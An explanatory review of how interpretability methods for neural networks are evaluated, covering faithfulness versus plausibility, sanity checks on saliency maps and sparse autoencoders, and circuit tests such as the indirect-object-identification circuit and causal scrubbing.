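# How to judge interpretability methods for AI models, and what they cost in human effort

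## What an interpretation claims, and five questions to ask of it

A neural network turns an input into an output through a long chain of arithmetic, using millions or billions of numbers set by training. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) note in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that developers design the training but not the mechanisms it produces, which in almost all cases they do not understand. The field of interpretability tries to supply this understanding. It produces interpretations, or explanations, which are claims about what part of a model does or why the model gave a certain output.

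Sharkey and colleagues describe interpreting a network in three steps. Researchers break the network into parts, form a hypothesis about what each part does, and test the hypothesis. If the test fails, they need a better hypothesis or a better way to divide the network. Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to reach some other practical goal.

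A black-box method uses only a model's inputs and outputs, for example by comparing its answers to the same question in French and in English. A white-box method reads or changes the model's internals. Black-box methods are quick and need few resources. But Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of methods up to mid-2026, that black-box methods may not reveal how a model works, because two models can behave identically on every test while one relies on sound computation and the other on a brittle shortcut. White-box methods might distinguish the two, but they need access that a company's customers rarely have.

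### The parts and the tools

Most current work concerns language models, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and predict the next token. Each layer of the model computes lists of numbers called activations. Unlike the parameters, which stay fixed once training ends, the activations change with every input, and a researcher with white-box access can record or overwrite any of them.

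A neuron is one position in such a list. It computes a weighted sum of incoming numbers, passes the sum through a simple function, and sends the result onward. Researchers say it "fires" when its value is high. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to unrelated things, so neurons are less natural units to study than they seem. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* describes one that was active on academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

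A feature is a direction or pattern across many activations that researchers take to stand for one concept. It might combine a lot of one neuron, a little of a second and a negative amount of a third. Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023) split a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features. Barez and colleagues require that a feature go along with its concept and that changing the feature also change the behaviour related to that concept.

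Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are a common tool for finding features. An SAE is a second, smaller network that takes a list of activations *h* and computes a much longer list *z*, in which nearly every entry is zero. It then rebuilds *h* as *Dz*, where each column of *D* is one feature in a learned dictionary. Training minimises

‖*h* − *Dz*‖² + λ‖*z*‖₁

The left-hand term penalises poor reconstruction. The right-hand term adds up the sizes of the entries in *z*, which pushes most of them to zero, and λ sets the strength of that push. The SAE does not name its features, so a person or another model has to look at the texts that activate each one and write a description.

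A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections said to carry out one behaviour. One well-known circuit completes repeated sequences, so that a model given A B C A B predicts C. In a small two-layer model, this circuit needs two kinds of attention head, which are components that move information between token positions. The first kind stores at each position a record of the token before it. The second kind picks out the position whose record matches the current token, B. The token at that position is C, which the model then predicts.

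Attribution gives each input word or internal component a score for how much it contributed to an output. Some methods compute the score from how sensitive the output is to small changes. Barez and colleagues warn that different attribution methods can produce substantially different explanations of the same prediction.

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict a property, such as the language of a sentence, from a model's activations. A high score shows that the activations contain this information, but the model may never use it.

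Steering changes behaviour by adding a vector to the activations. Ablation replaces a component's activation with zero, an average, or its value on another input, to see what changes. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) applied both to language. Adding a "language direction" reliably switched the language several models wrote in, although the best layer for this varied by model. Removing the direction did not fully erase the model's representation of language. A direction can therefore be enough to control a behaviour without being its only cause.

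### Five questions about a French neuron

Suppose a researcher claims that a particular neuron detects French text. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) found similar examples in real models. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, they trained probes that could use only a few neurons, sometimes just one, and found single neurons that were active almost exclusively on French.

**Is it true of the model?** The sentence could mean at least three things: the neuron fires on French input, it pushes the model towards French output, or the model needs it to handle French. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) therefore scores a feature's relation to the input and to the output separately. *CRANE* (2026) uses the third meaning and assigns a set of neurons to French only if interfering with it harms French disproportionately more than other languages.

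For the reading about input, the usual measures are precision, the share of the neuron's firings that fall on French, and recall, the share of French on which it fires. Gurnee and colleagues combine the two as

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

High precision with low recall suggests something narrower than French, perhaps French nouns. Even a perfect detection score can mislead. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) lists a neuron with a score of 1.000 whose description is French connectors and conjunctions, which are only part of French. One of the neurons listed for English is described as firing on tokens for "Answer" and also scores 1.000, presumably because the English prompts contained that word.

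To test whether the model needs the French neuron, Gurnee and colleagues set it to zero. In a model with 70 million parameters and about 12,000 neurons, this raised the prediction error (loss) on French by an average of 8% per sequence. In a model with 6.9 billion parameters and about 524,000 neurons, setting one such neuron to zero raised the loss by 0.2%. So the claim fairly describes something important in the small model and something minor in the large one. The French neuron also fired on French names in non-French text. Gurnee and colleagues think these neurons probably do have a single meaning, but they call this extremely difficult to prove because one would have to settle what counts as French, then search billions of tokens for rare exceptions. Researchers call an explanation faithful when it accurately reflects the model's computation, and plausible when it merely convinces people.

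**Would the same test give the same answer again?** A different random seed, set of texts or selection rule may pick out different neurons. The common rule for finding language-specific neurons treats a neuron as active when its value is above zero and measures how unevenly that activity spreads across languages. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) instead compares the whole range of values, including negative ones. Ablating the neurons it selected did up to 4.9 times as much damage per neuron to the model's performance in the target language as ablating those selected by the common rule.

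**Can a person understand and use it?** "Detects French" is easy to understand, but it is harder to show that people can use it. Barez and colleagues propose measuring how often people correctly predict the model's behaviour with the explanation, then subtracting how often they do so without it. A similar test works for repairs. If a model keeps switching to French by mistake, we could measure how much more often engineers fix it after being told about the neuron.

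**Does it achieve more than a simpler method?** The right comparison depends on the purpose. For flagging French documents, it is ordinary language-identification software, which reads the text directly and needs no access to the model. For stopping French replies, it is a line in the prompt asking for English. For scientific purposes, it is random neurons or a probe on the whole layer. Barez and colleagues list the lack of such baselines among the field's persistent faults.

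**What did it take to obtain?** This interpretation required labelled text in several languages, computing time to record activations, and an expert's time to read examples and rule out other explanations. Gurnee and colleagues point out that the labelled text can be reused for other models. The follow-up analysis has to start again for each neuron.

### Three levels of evaluation

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) sets out the standard scheme for testing explanations. Its three levels differ in who takes part and how realistic the task is.

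Application-grounded evaluation tests explanations with real users doing a real task. For example, doctors make diagnoses with and without the explanation, or students take a test after using a system that gives homework hints. An important baseline is how well human-written explanations help with the same task. This level takes the most effort, since it requires experts' time and careful design, but it gives the strongest evidence because it measures how well the explanation works for its intended use. For the French neuron, the participants would be the engineers with the misbehaving model.

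Human-grounded evaluation still uses people but gives them a simpler task. Lay volunteers can take part, so studies are larger and cheaper. Volunteers might choose the better of two explanations, predict the model's output from an explanation and an input, or say how the input would have to change to change the output. For example, given a neuron labelled "detects French", a volunteer could guess which of ten new sentences makes it fire. Such a study can show that people understand an explanation, but not that understanding it helps them at work.

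Functionally-grounded evaluation uses a formal proxy for quality instead of human participants, such as the sparsity of a model, the F1 score of a neuron or the damage from ablating it. It needs few resources, and a computer can repeat it thousands of times. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider it most appropriate once human experiments have validated the proxy, though they also allow it for immature methods and where human experiments would be unethical. They want the levels of evaluation to inform one another and the type of evaluation to match the claim.

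In practice, most papers use the level that takes the least human effort. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, found 18,254 papers on explainable AI. Only 253 used terms that suggested tests with people, and 128 of those, or 0.7% of the total, had run one. The search matched keywords in titles and abstracts, so it will have missed some studies, but even a tenfold undercount would leave the share at 7%. Even among the 128, 13 did not report how many people took part, and many asked participants little more than whether the explanation seemed explainable.

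More human studies would not answer every question, though. Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying VXAI*, reviewed 362 publications on evaluation without human participants and sorted their metrics into 41 groups. They accept that human studies remain the gold standard for whether explanations help humans. But a person who sees a strange explanation cannot tell whether the method has failed or the model is flawed. We need tests on the model to find out whether the French neuron does what its label describes, even if many volunteers like the label.

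### Two lists from 2026

*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) takes its criteria from science in general. A claim should be falsifiable, meaning that some test could prove it wrong; reproducible, meaning that it holds across repeated runs and under changes to the data; and predictive, meaning that it states in advance what the model will do in conditions nobody has tried yet. The first criterion builds on *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020), which criticises attractive visualisations for encouraging unverified intuitions.

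Lee and colleagues illustrate the danger with a model that translates English into Spanish and must choose a gender for "doctor". One neuron drives the choice of the masculine article. In their imagined training data, every doctor is male and every male is a doctor, so "fires for doctors" and "fires for males" fit equally well. The model is biased if the neuron fires for doctors, but not if it fires for males. Only cases missing from that data, such as a female doctor, can show which description is right. The French neuron has the same problem if all the French in the test is formal, because "formal French" fits as well as "French" until the neuron is tested on slang.

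In this position paper, they also rate four families of methods, by judgement rather than measurement, and none meets all three criteria. SAEs get "maybe" for falsifiability and prediction but fail on reproducibility. Probes do best, with a pass on reproducibility and "maybe" on the other two.

Barez and colleagues propose five dimensions for judging interpretations. Attribution faithfulness means that a method's scores match what happens when researchers intervene on the components. Completeness is how much of the behaviour the identified parts account for. Stability means that the results hold under changes that should not matter, such as different random seeds or paraphrases. Causal validity means that the parts are necessary and sufficient for the behaviour, and specific to it. Human interpretability means that people can understand and use the result.

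| Question | Lee and colleagues | Barez and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Is it true of the model? | Falsifiable, predictive | Attribution faithfulness, completeness, causal validity |
| Same answer again? | Reproducible | Stability |
| Can a person understand and use it? | No separate criterion | Human interpretability |
| More than a simpler method? | No separate criterion | A step in the protocol, not a dimension |
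| What did it cost? | No separate criterion | A limitation of the framework, not a dimension |

The lists agree on truth and repeatability but cover less beyond those. A method could satisfy all three of Lee and colleagues' criteria and still perform worse than a one-line prompt. Dembinsky and colleagues do include efficiency among their seven desiderata.

### Why no single number will do

A single score may not be enough to answer even one of the five questions. Suppose a neuron fires on 95% of French tokens and 5% of all others. On a test set that is half French, its precision, recall and F1 are all 0.95. On 100,000 tokens of web text, of which 1% are French, the same neuron fires on 950 French tokens and 4,950 others, so its precision drops to 0.16 and its F1 to 0.28. Gurnee and colleagues found a real example in a neuron that scored above 0.95 as a detector of paper titles, even though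 titles made up less than half of what activated it and most of the rest were section headings.

The difficulty is worse across questions, because an interpretation that does well on one may do badly on another. A neuron can be an excellent detector of French and, as in the larger model above, hardly affect the model's performance. A label can be clear to everyone and still be wrong. If the scores were added together, a false interpretation could still score well because it was clear or took little effort to produce. Any choice of weights would also depend on the purpose, since an auditor and a curious scientist will not put the same effort into learning the same fact. Barez and colleagues state that "no single dimension suffices" and ask researchers to report scores on all five, including the unfavourable ones. They concede that this takes a lot of resources, perhaps too many for large studies,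 and that the thresholds for success may have no theoretical basis.

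## Explanations that look right but do not describe the model

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning. An explanation can have either without the other. Suppose a model that rates film reviews has learned to rely on exclamation marks, because most positive reviews in its training data ended with one. A user asks why it rated a review as positive and gets a heat-map, which colours each word by its importance to the output. Most readers will accept a map that highlights "wonderful" and "moving", even though the model relied on the exclamation mark. Many will assume the software is broken if the map highlights only the exclamation mark, although that explanation is faithful.

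Some methods are almost designed to produce plausible explanations. One trains a second component to write reasons for the model's outputs, using human-written reasons as examples. The component learns what a good reason sounds like, but its text need not reflect what the model computed. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and believes the explanation shows how the model reached that prediction. They think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case here, since it has legal consequences.

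People's ratings can't show whether an explanation describes the model, because anyone able to judge that would already understand the model and not need the explanation. Better decisions by users don't show it either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system whose heat-maps highlight random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions by trusting the heat-maps that looked more sensible, even though none of them showed how the model reached its answer.

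Tests of faithfulness therefore rely on assumptions, and Jacovi and Goldberg found three in the literature: that two models make the same predictions only if they reason the same way, that a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs only if its reasoning is similar, and that each part of an input contributes independently of the rest. All three are open to doubt. For example, Barez and colleagues warn that two models can behave identically but use different mechanisms, which would violate the first assumption. Jacovi and Goldberg expect strict faithfulness to be unattainable and want researchers to measure degrees of it for particular models, tasks or inputs. Six years later, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still calls faithfulness an open validation problem, because different tests can lead to different conclusions across tasks and models.

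### Negative controls

Researchers can test an interpretability method by applying it where there is nothing to find and checking whether its output still looks good, much as a laboratory runs a virus test on blood known to be clean. For the French neuron, they could search for French detectors in an untrained network. If they found neurons that scored just as high, a high score would not be evidence that training had produced a French detector.

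*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) made well known the idea that an explanation can look right without describing the model. A saliency map is a heat map over the pixels of an image. The simplest kind shows the gradient, which is how much the model's score for a class would change if each pixel changed slightly. A variant called guided backpropagation produces cleaner pictures by setting negative values to zero as it works backward through the network.

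Adebayo and colleagues ran two tests. In the first, they replaced the model's learned weights with random ones, layer by layer from output to input, and compared the maps before and after. In the second, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new model until it had memorised more than 95% of them. This model did no better than guessing on new images. If a map for a medical scan stays the same when the model is trained on randomly assigned diagnoses, it cannot explain how scans relate to diagnoses.

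The plain gradient passed both tests, as did Grad-CAM, a method that produces coarser maps from a late layer of the network. Guided backpropagation failed. Its maps hardly changed even when the whole network was random, and they resembled the output of an edge detector, a filter that outlines shapes without using any model. Another popular method, integrated gradients, adds up gradients on the way from a blank image to the real one. Its map of a bird still showed a bird after Adebayo and colleagues had randomised several blocks of the network. Someone looking only at the maps would have missed that the ranking of the pixels by signed value lost all correlation with the original almost as soon as the top layers were randomised.

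Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, replied that a method can fail the test because of the task. A picture of a handwritten digit contains only the digit, so a trained model and a random one might both lead to a map of the digit, and for the trained model that map would be correct. They built tasks where the right map should differ from a random model's map. One showed two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. On these tasks, guided backpropagation gave accurate maps that clearly differed from those of a random network. They still agree that nobody should explain a model with a method that doesn't depend on the model, but they worry that the test, done carefully, may be too easy to pass to help anyone choose between methods.

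An incorrect method can easily pass a randomisation test. Passing shows only that the method's output depends on whatever the researchers randomised, such as the weights or the labels. If a method passes, it would still pass with its ranking reversed, so that the least important pixels come out brightest, because the reversed maps change with the model just as much as the originals.

### Removing the pixels that matter

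A more direct test of a saliency map is to delete the pixels it marks as important and see whether the model gets worse. But a model may fail on a damaged image simply because it has never seen damaged images. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured the size of this effect in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. They replaced a random 90% of the pixels in images from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, with the average colour. A trained network's accuracy fell from 77% to 0.5%. A new network trained on images damaged in the same way reached 64%, so most of the information was still in the images.

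In their remove-and-retrain test, Hooker and colleagues deleted the top-ranked pixels from every training and test image, trained new networks from scratch, and measured their accuracy. Lower accuracy indicates a better ranking. They repeated the training five times for each method and each share of deleted pixels, on three image collections. As controls, they used a random ranking and an edge filter, neither of which depends on the model.

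Plain gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation did no better than the random ranking, and usually did worse. Plain gradients had passed the randomisation tests but failed this one. Two methods did far better than random. Both compute maps for many noisy copies of the image, then one averages the squared maps and the other takes their variance.

The test itself has a flaw. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, blurred saliency maps before running it. Blurring a finished map cannot add information about the model, because the blur does not use the model, yet it improved the score in 76 of 81 comparisons. The reason seems to be the shape of the deleted area. On a set of bird photographs with half of each image deleted, retrained networks reached 71% accuracy when the deleted pixels were randomly scattered, but only 28% when they formed one random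 rectangle. Neighbouring pixels carry much the same information, so scattered gaps are easy to fill in.

Song and colleagues also give an example in which an image has two pixels and its label is the value of the left one. A faithful map marks whichever pixel a given model relies on. If the model relies on the right-hand pixel, the test deletes that pixel, and the label can still be read from the left one. A map that always marks the left pixel, whatever the model, scores better. Remove-and-retrain measures how much information about the label the map removes from the data, which need not be the information the model used. This also casts some doubt on Hooker and colleagues' two best-scoring methods, which they describe as appearing to remove whole objects. Part of the advantage may come from deleting compact areas, and a random rectangle would have been a stricter control than random pixels.

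### A neuron with three meanings

The usual way to label a neuron in a language model is to collect the texts that activate it most and look for a common theme. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) did this for BERT, a Google language model, in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*. The top sentences for neuron 221 in the last layer shared a convincing theme within each set of texts, but the theme changed from one set to another. The top questions from the website Quora asked about the meaning of songs, the top Wikipedia sentences described historical events and began with a date, and the top sentences from novels showed characters pulling things out of pockets and briefcases.

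To see how common this was, Bolukbasi and colleagues took the ten top sentences for each of 25 neurons and asked two annotators whether they shared a pattern. As controls, they added 33 random directions (arbitrary mixtures of all the neurons) and 29 sets of ten sentences drawn at random. The annotators did not know which sets were the random draws. Both annotators found a pattern for 80% of the neurons, 82% of the random directions, and 14% of the random sets.

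The patterns are real, but they are not evidence that a neuron is a special unit of meaning, because arbitrary directions show patterns just as clear. Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion partly to how BERT arranges its activations, with similar sentences close together. The sentences furthest along any direction therefore tend to come from one cluster and share a theme. Each dataset also occupies its own region, so the same direction picks out a different cluster and theme in a new dataset. Across four datasets, the researchers found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron. They recommend testing every label on several datasets.

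### Autoencoders on untrained models

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) should improve on single neurons, since they are designed to find directions that each stand for one concept. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested SAEs with the control that Adebayo and colleagues had used on saliency maps. They trained SAEs on Pythia, a family of transformers (the standard design for language models) with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on several random versions of the same models. In one version, they replaced every weight with random noise of the same average and spread as the original. Another kept the learned embeddings, the lists of numbers that stand for each token, and randomised the rest. A third was Pythia before training. They also fed the trained model fresh noise in place of each token, so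 that even a repeated token produced a different input each time.

They then had a language model describe 100 features from each SAE. To test the descriptions, they gave a language model a text with certain tokens marked and had it judge from the description whether these were the tokens that activate the feature. In the largest Pythia, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while those for the noise inputs stayed near chance. In the smallest Pythia, the random versions scored noticeably lower. That result fits with Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity*, which had found a clear gap between trained and random models with a single layer.

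How can a random network have interpretable features? One possibility is that it passes on structure that was already in the text. Suppose the input *x* is already a sparse mixture of the kind an SAE looks for, *x* = *Dz*. Multiplying by any weight matrix *W* gives

*Wx* = (*WD*)*z*

which is the same sparse mixture with a different dictionary. A random layer scrambles each word, but it scrambles it the same way every time, so an SAE can still learn a feature that fires on that word. Such features are easy to describe and therefore score well.

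Heap and colleagues found some support for this by measuring how widely each feature's activation spreads over different tokens. In the trained models the spread grew from layer to layer, as expected if later layers represent more abstract things. In the random models it stayed low, and features tended to fire on one or a few tokens. So the SAEs did find something different in trained models, but the standard scores did not reflect it. Heap and colleagues say they are not claiming that SAEs capture only what a random model contains. They also allow that an SAE might faithfully describe a random network's simple computation. In that case the high scores would be correct, but they would not be evidence of what the model had learned.

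### Autoencoders with random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, left the language model alone and randomised part of the SAE: either the encoder, which sets how active each feature is, or the decoder, which holds the features' directions. They built three baselines:

- **Frozen decoder.** Every feature gets a random direction that never changes. Training can only adjust when each feature fires.
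- **Frozen encoder.** The weights that determine which inputs activate each feature are random and never change. Training can adjust the threshold for firing and the direction.
- **Soft-frozen decoder.** Directions start out random and can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point. A cosine similarity of 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle, so 0.8 allows a turn of about 37 degrees.

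They trained these alongside ordinary SAEs, mainly on Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, and compared them on standard scores. For interpretability, one copy of GPT-4o-mini described a feature and another used the description to predict which texts activated it. For sparse probing, they picked the single feature that best separated texts with and without some concept, such as positive sentiment, and measured how well it did so. For causal editing, they copied feature values from one word to another, for example from "Tokyo" to "Paris", and checked whether the model then placed Paris in Japan but still gave French as its language.

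The headline results are close: 0.87 for the baselines against 0.90 for trained SAEs on interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 on sparse probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 on causal editing. But these figures do not all belong to the same baseline. The detailed results for one type of SAE, averaged over three training runs, look like this:

| Score | Fully trained | Frozen decoder | Frozen encoder | Soft-frozen decoder |
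|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of variance reconstructed | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.48 | 0.79 |
| Sparse probing | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.66 |
| Causal editing | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.73 |

The 0.69 comes from the frozen decoder, which does badly on causal editing. The 0.73 comes from the soft-frozen decoder, which also nearly matches the trained SAE on interpretability. With a frozen encoder, only about 30% of features scored above 0.7 on interpretability.

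The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than it sounds. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that there is practically no chance that any starting direction lies within the permitted range of a given true feature, which rules out a close match. However, a direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its random start can still have a similarity of 0.6 to one of the model's features, whereas two random directions in this space typically have about 0.02. Training can therefore put a good deal of real information into these directions. The causal-editing scores fit this reading, falling from 0.73 to 0.68 when the required similarity rises from 0.8 to 0.95, and to about 0.56 when the directions cannot move at all. Korznikov and colleagues put more weight on the small size of the drop to 0.68.

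Their narrower conclusion, that a good score on these metrics does not show that an SAE has found the model's features, is better supported. Sparse probing is the clearest case, because the test picks the best of the SAE's 73,728 features for each concept, and even that many random directions will include some that correlate with the concept by luck. Trained SAEs did beat the baselines by a statistically significant margin in 21 of 30 comparisons on sparse probing and 20 of 30 on causal editing, but the margins were often small. In a later layer of the same model, the causal-editing scores were nearly equal, at 0.51 for the trained SAE and 0.49 for a fully frozen decoder.

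Korznikov and colleagues also tested SAEs on artificial data whose true features they knew. They used 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space as the features and built each data point by adding up about 20 of them. The SAEs had the right number of features and the right sparsity. When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, four types of SAE each reconstructed about 71% of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7–9% of the true features, almost all of them common ones. The fourth, TopK, which keeps a fixed number of features active for every input, recovered 43%. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% and the other three almost none, though they still reconstructed about 67% of the variance. Good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that an SAE has found the right features. Unlike real features, the artificial ones occur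 independently of one another, and TopK's advantage did not carry over to the language model, where its frozen versions again came close to the trained one. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how the field evaluates SAEs and say explicitly that they are not a verdict against SAEs.

### Scores that do separate trained from untrained

Better metrics may fix part of the problem. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) studied SAEs on two vision models, CLIP and DINOv2, using two sets of photographs that people had already labelled. One set was labelled with attributes of birds, such as a striped belly, and the other with the objects in everyday scenes. For each attribute, they searched for up to three features that together fire on the images with that attribute and not on others,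 and scored the match with F1. They allowed several features because an SAE may split "striped belly" into one feature for stripes and another for bellies.

A feature could still match an attribute by coincidence, for instance if striped birds mostly sit on branches. So they used an image generator to make pairs of pictures that differ in one attribute, such as the same bird with a plain and a spotted breast. Their second score measures whether the matched features switch on when the attribute appears and off when it disappears.

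Researchers compared trained SAEs with an untrained SAE and with random activations. The matching score was clearly lower for both controls, and their score on edited pictures was almost zero. Three existing metrics were worse at distinguishing trained SAEs from the untrained one. One barely changed between them, another separated them on the everyday scenes but not on the birds, and the third gave the untrained SAE a higher score.

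This shows that a metric can pass a negative control, but it does not overturn the results on language models. Klotz and colleagues did not test the metrics that Korznikov and colleagues criticised. They also used an easier control, because an untrained SAE has not adapted to the data at all, whereas one half of each frozen baseline learned freely. Nobody has yet reported how a frozen decoder does on the edited pictures.

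The new scores also depend on human labels, which Jacovi and Goldberg advise against using to test faithfulness. If a vision model told birds apart by a texture that no annotator had listed, a feature that captured this texture perfectly would get no credit. The edited pictures show that a feature responds to spots on a bird's breast, but not whether the model uses that feature. To find out, researchers have to change the feature inside the model and see whether the output changes.

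## Testing a circuit by intervening on the model

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) ran the best-known test of this kind in *Interpretability in the Wild*. They looked for the parts of GPT-2 Small that correctly complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". GPT-2 Small is a 2019 OpenAI language model with 117 million parameters and 12 layers of 12 attention heads. The researchers wrote 15 templates for such sentences and filled them with random names, places and objects.

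A language model gives each possible next token a score called a logit, and a higher logit means a higher probability. Wang and colleagues measured the logit difference, which here is Mary's logit minus John's. It averaged 3.56 over 100,000 sentences, and a difference of that size makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one. The right name had the higher logit in 99.3% of the sentences.

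To find the circuit, they worked backwards from the output. They replaced one head's output along one route with its output for a sentence with other names, and looked for the heads where this reduced the logit difference most. The resulting circuit has 26 heads. It finds the names, drops the one that occurs twice and outputs the one that is left. At the second "John", duplicate-token heads record where the name appeared before. S-inhibition heads (S for subject) move this information to the end of the sentence, where it keeps the name-mover heads from attending to "John". The name movers then copy the remaining name, "Mary", to the output. The circuit also includes negative name movers, which lower the right name's logit, perhaps because hedging reduces the model's loss when it is wrong. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reports that the example is now so well known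 that GPT-5 describes the circuit on request, which makes it a poor test for AI agents that label components.

### Three ways to remove a part

If the circuit is right, the model should still answer "Mary" when researchers remove everything outside the circuit. They cannot just delete a head, because later layers require some input from it, so they have to replace its output with another value. There are three common choices for that value.

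Suppose one number in a head's output is 3 on half of all sentences and 5 on the other half, including the sentence about Mary and John. Zero ablation sets it to 0. The model never produces that value, and later layers may rely on a number around 4, so the model may fail for reasons unrelated to Mary and John. Mean ablation sets it to the average, 4. This keeps the usual level and removes the variation between sentences, but 4 also never occurs. Resampling ablation copies the number from a run on another sentence, so it will be 3 or 5. Both values are realistic, but the number no longer depends on the sentence about Mary and John.

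Wang and colleagues found zero ablation noisy and used mean ablation instead. They averaged over sentences with three different names, such as "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi gave a drink to". In every sentence of the Mary and John type, one name occurs twice, so an average over those sentences would preserve the information that a name is repeated, which the circuit is supposed to detect. They also averaged within each template, because the fifth word may be a verb in one template and a name in another.

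Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* argues for resampling. When researchers call a part unimportant, they usually mean that it carries none of the information about the particular input that the task needs, not that the model would work without it. Resampling tests that claim directly, because the part keeps its normal range of values and loses only its link to the input. Replacing the part's values with zeros or averages tests a slightly different model.

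### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

A circuit's faithfulness is how much of the model's performance remains when researchers ablate everything else. Wang and colleagues measured a logit difference of about 3.10 for their circuit and 3.56 for the whole model, so the circuit kept 87%. However, they ablated only attention heads for this measurement and left the MLPs intact. MLPs are layers that process each token position separately, and the model could not do the task when the researchers knocked out all of them after the first. The 87% is therefore the performance kept by the 26 heads together with all the MLPs.

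A plain percentage also gives credit for performance that needs no circuit at all. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, subtract it:

faithfulness = (*m*(circuit) − *m*(empty)) / (*m*(model) − *m*(empty))

Here *m* is the logit difference, and "empty" is the model with every component ablated. Suppose the logit difference is 4.0 for the whole model, 0.5 with everything ablated and 3.5 for the circuit. Then

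faithfulness = (3.5 − 0.5) / (4.0 − 0.5) = 3.0 / 3.5 ≈ 0.86

The plain ratio, 3.5/4.0, is 0.875, so a good circuit scores about the same either way. But a useless circuit with a logit difference of 0.5 has a plain ratio of 0.125 and a normalised score of 0. Scores can also exceed 1. A circuit that leaves out the negative name movers might reach a logit difference of 4.7 and score 1.2. That makes it a worse description of the model, because it would do the task better than the model does.

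A circuit can be faithful even if it leaves out the model's backup components. When Wang and colleagues knocked out all the name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads took over the copying. They called these heads backup name movers and added eight of them to the circuit. A model might also contain two separate circuits that can each do the task alone. An explanation that described only one would be perfectly faithful but would omit the other.

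Completeness is meant to catch this. Write *M* for the model, *C* for the circuit and *F* for the average logit difference. A circuit is complete if, for every set *K* of its parts,

|*F*(*C* without *K*) − *F*(*M* without *K*)|

is small. In other words, damage to the circuit should hurt it as much as the same damage hurts the whole model. With two separate circuits, let *K* be everything in the one that the researchers found. The circuit then has nothing left, while the model still works, so the gap is large.

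Testing every *K* is impractical because 26 heads alone have about 67 million subsets. Wang and colleagues tried random sets and whole groups of heads, and found small gaps. Then they built sets one part at a time, always adding the part that widened the gap most. This search found gaps of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference, so the circuit failed the hardest version of the test. The sets mixed heads from several groups, and the researchers could not say what most of them had in common.

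A circuit is minimal if every part is needed. For each part *v*, there should be some set *K* of other parts in the circuit such that removing *v* makes a large difference once *K* is gone. Researchers have to remove *K* first because removing a backup name mover has little effect while the ordinary name movers still work. In these tests, removing each part of the circuit changed the logit difference by at least 1% of its original value, which is a low threshold.

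Wang and colleagues also scored a simpler circuit without the backup and negative heads. Its logit difference was within 0.1 of the model's, while the full circuit's was off by 0.46, so a researcher who looked only at faithfulness would have chosen the simpler one. It was clearly less complete under random knockouts, but the step-by-step search found similarly large gaps in both circuits.

### Causal scrubbing

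Ablating everything outside a circuit tests which parts matter but not what they do, so a circuit could score 0.86 even if all its heads were mislabelled. Causal scrubbing is stricter because it also replaces activations inside the circuit.

Researchers first write their hypothesis as a diagram of steps and match each step to a part of the model. In an example from Redwood Research, the input contains three numbers. The hypothesis is that part A checks whether the first number is greater than 3, part B does the same for the second, and part D is positive if either check succeeds. The third number and part C do not matter. If this is right, researchers can replace A's activation on the input (5, 6, 7) with its activation on (8, 0, 4), because 8 is also greater than 3. They can take C's activation from any input. The procedure starts at the output and works back towards the input, making random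 replacements of both kinds wherever the hypothesis allows them. If the hypothesis is correct, performance stays the same, so a drop is evidence against it.

In the Mary and John example, we could test whether a duplicate-token head carries only the position of the repeated name. We would replace the head's activation with its activation from another sentence where the repeated name appears in the same positions, whatever that name is. If performance fell, the head would have to carry more than the name's position.

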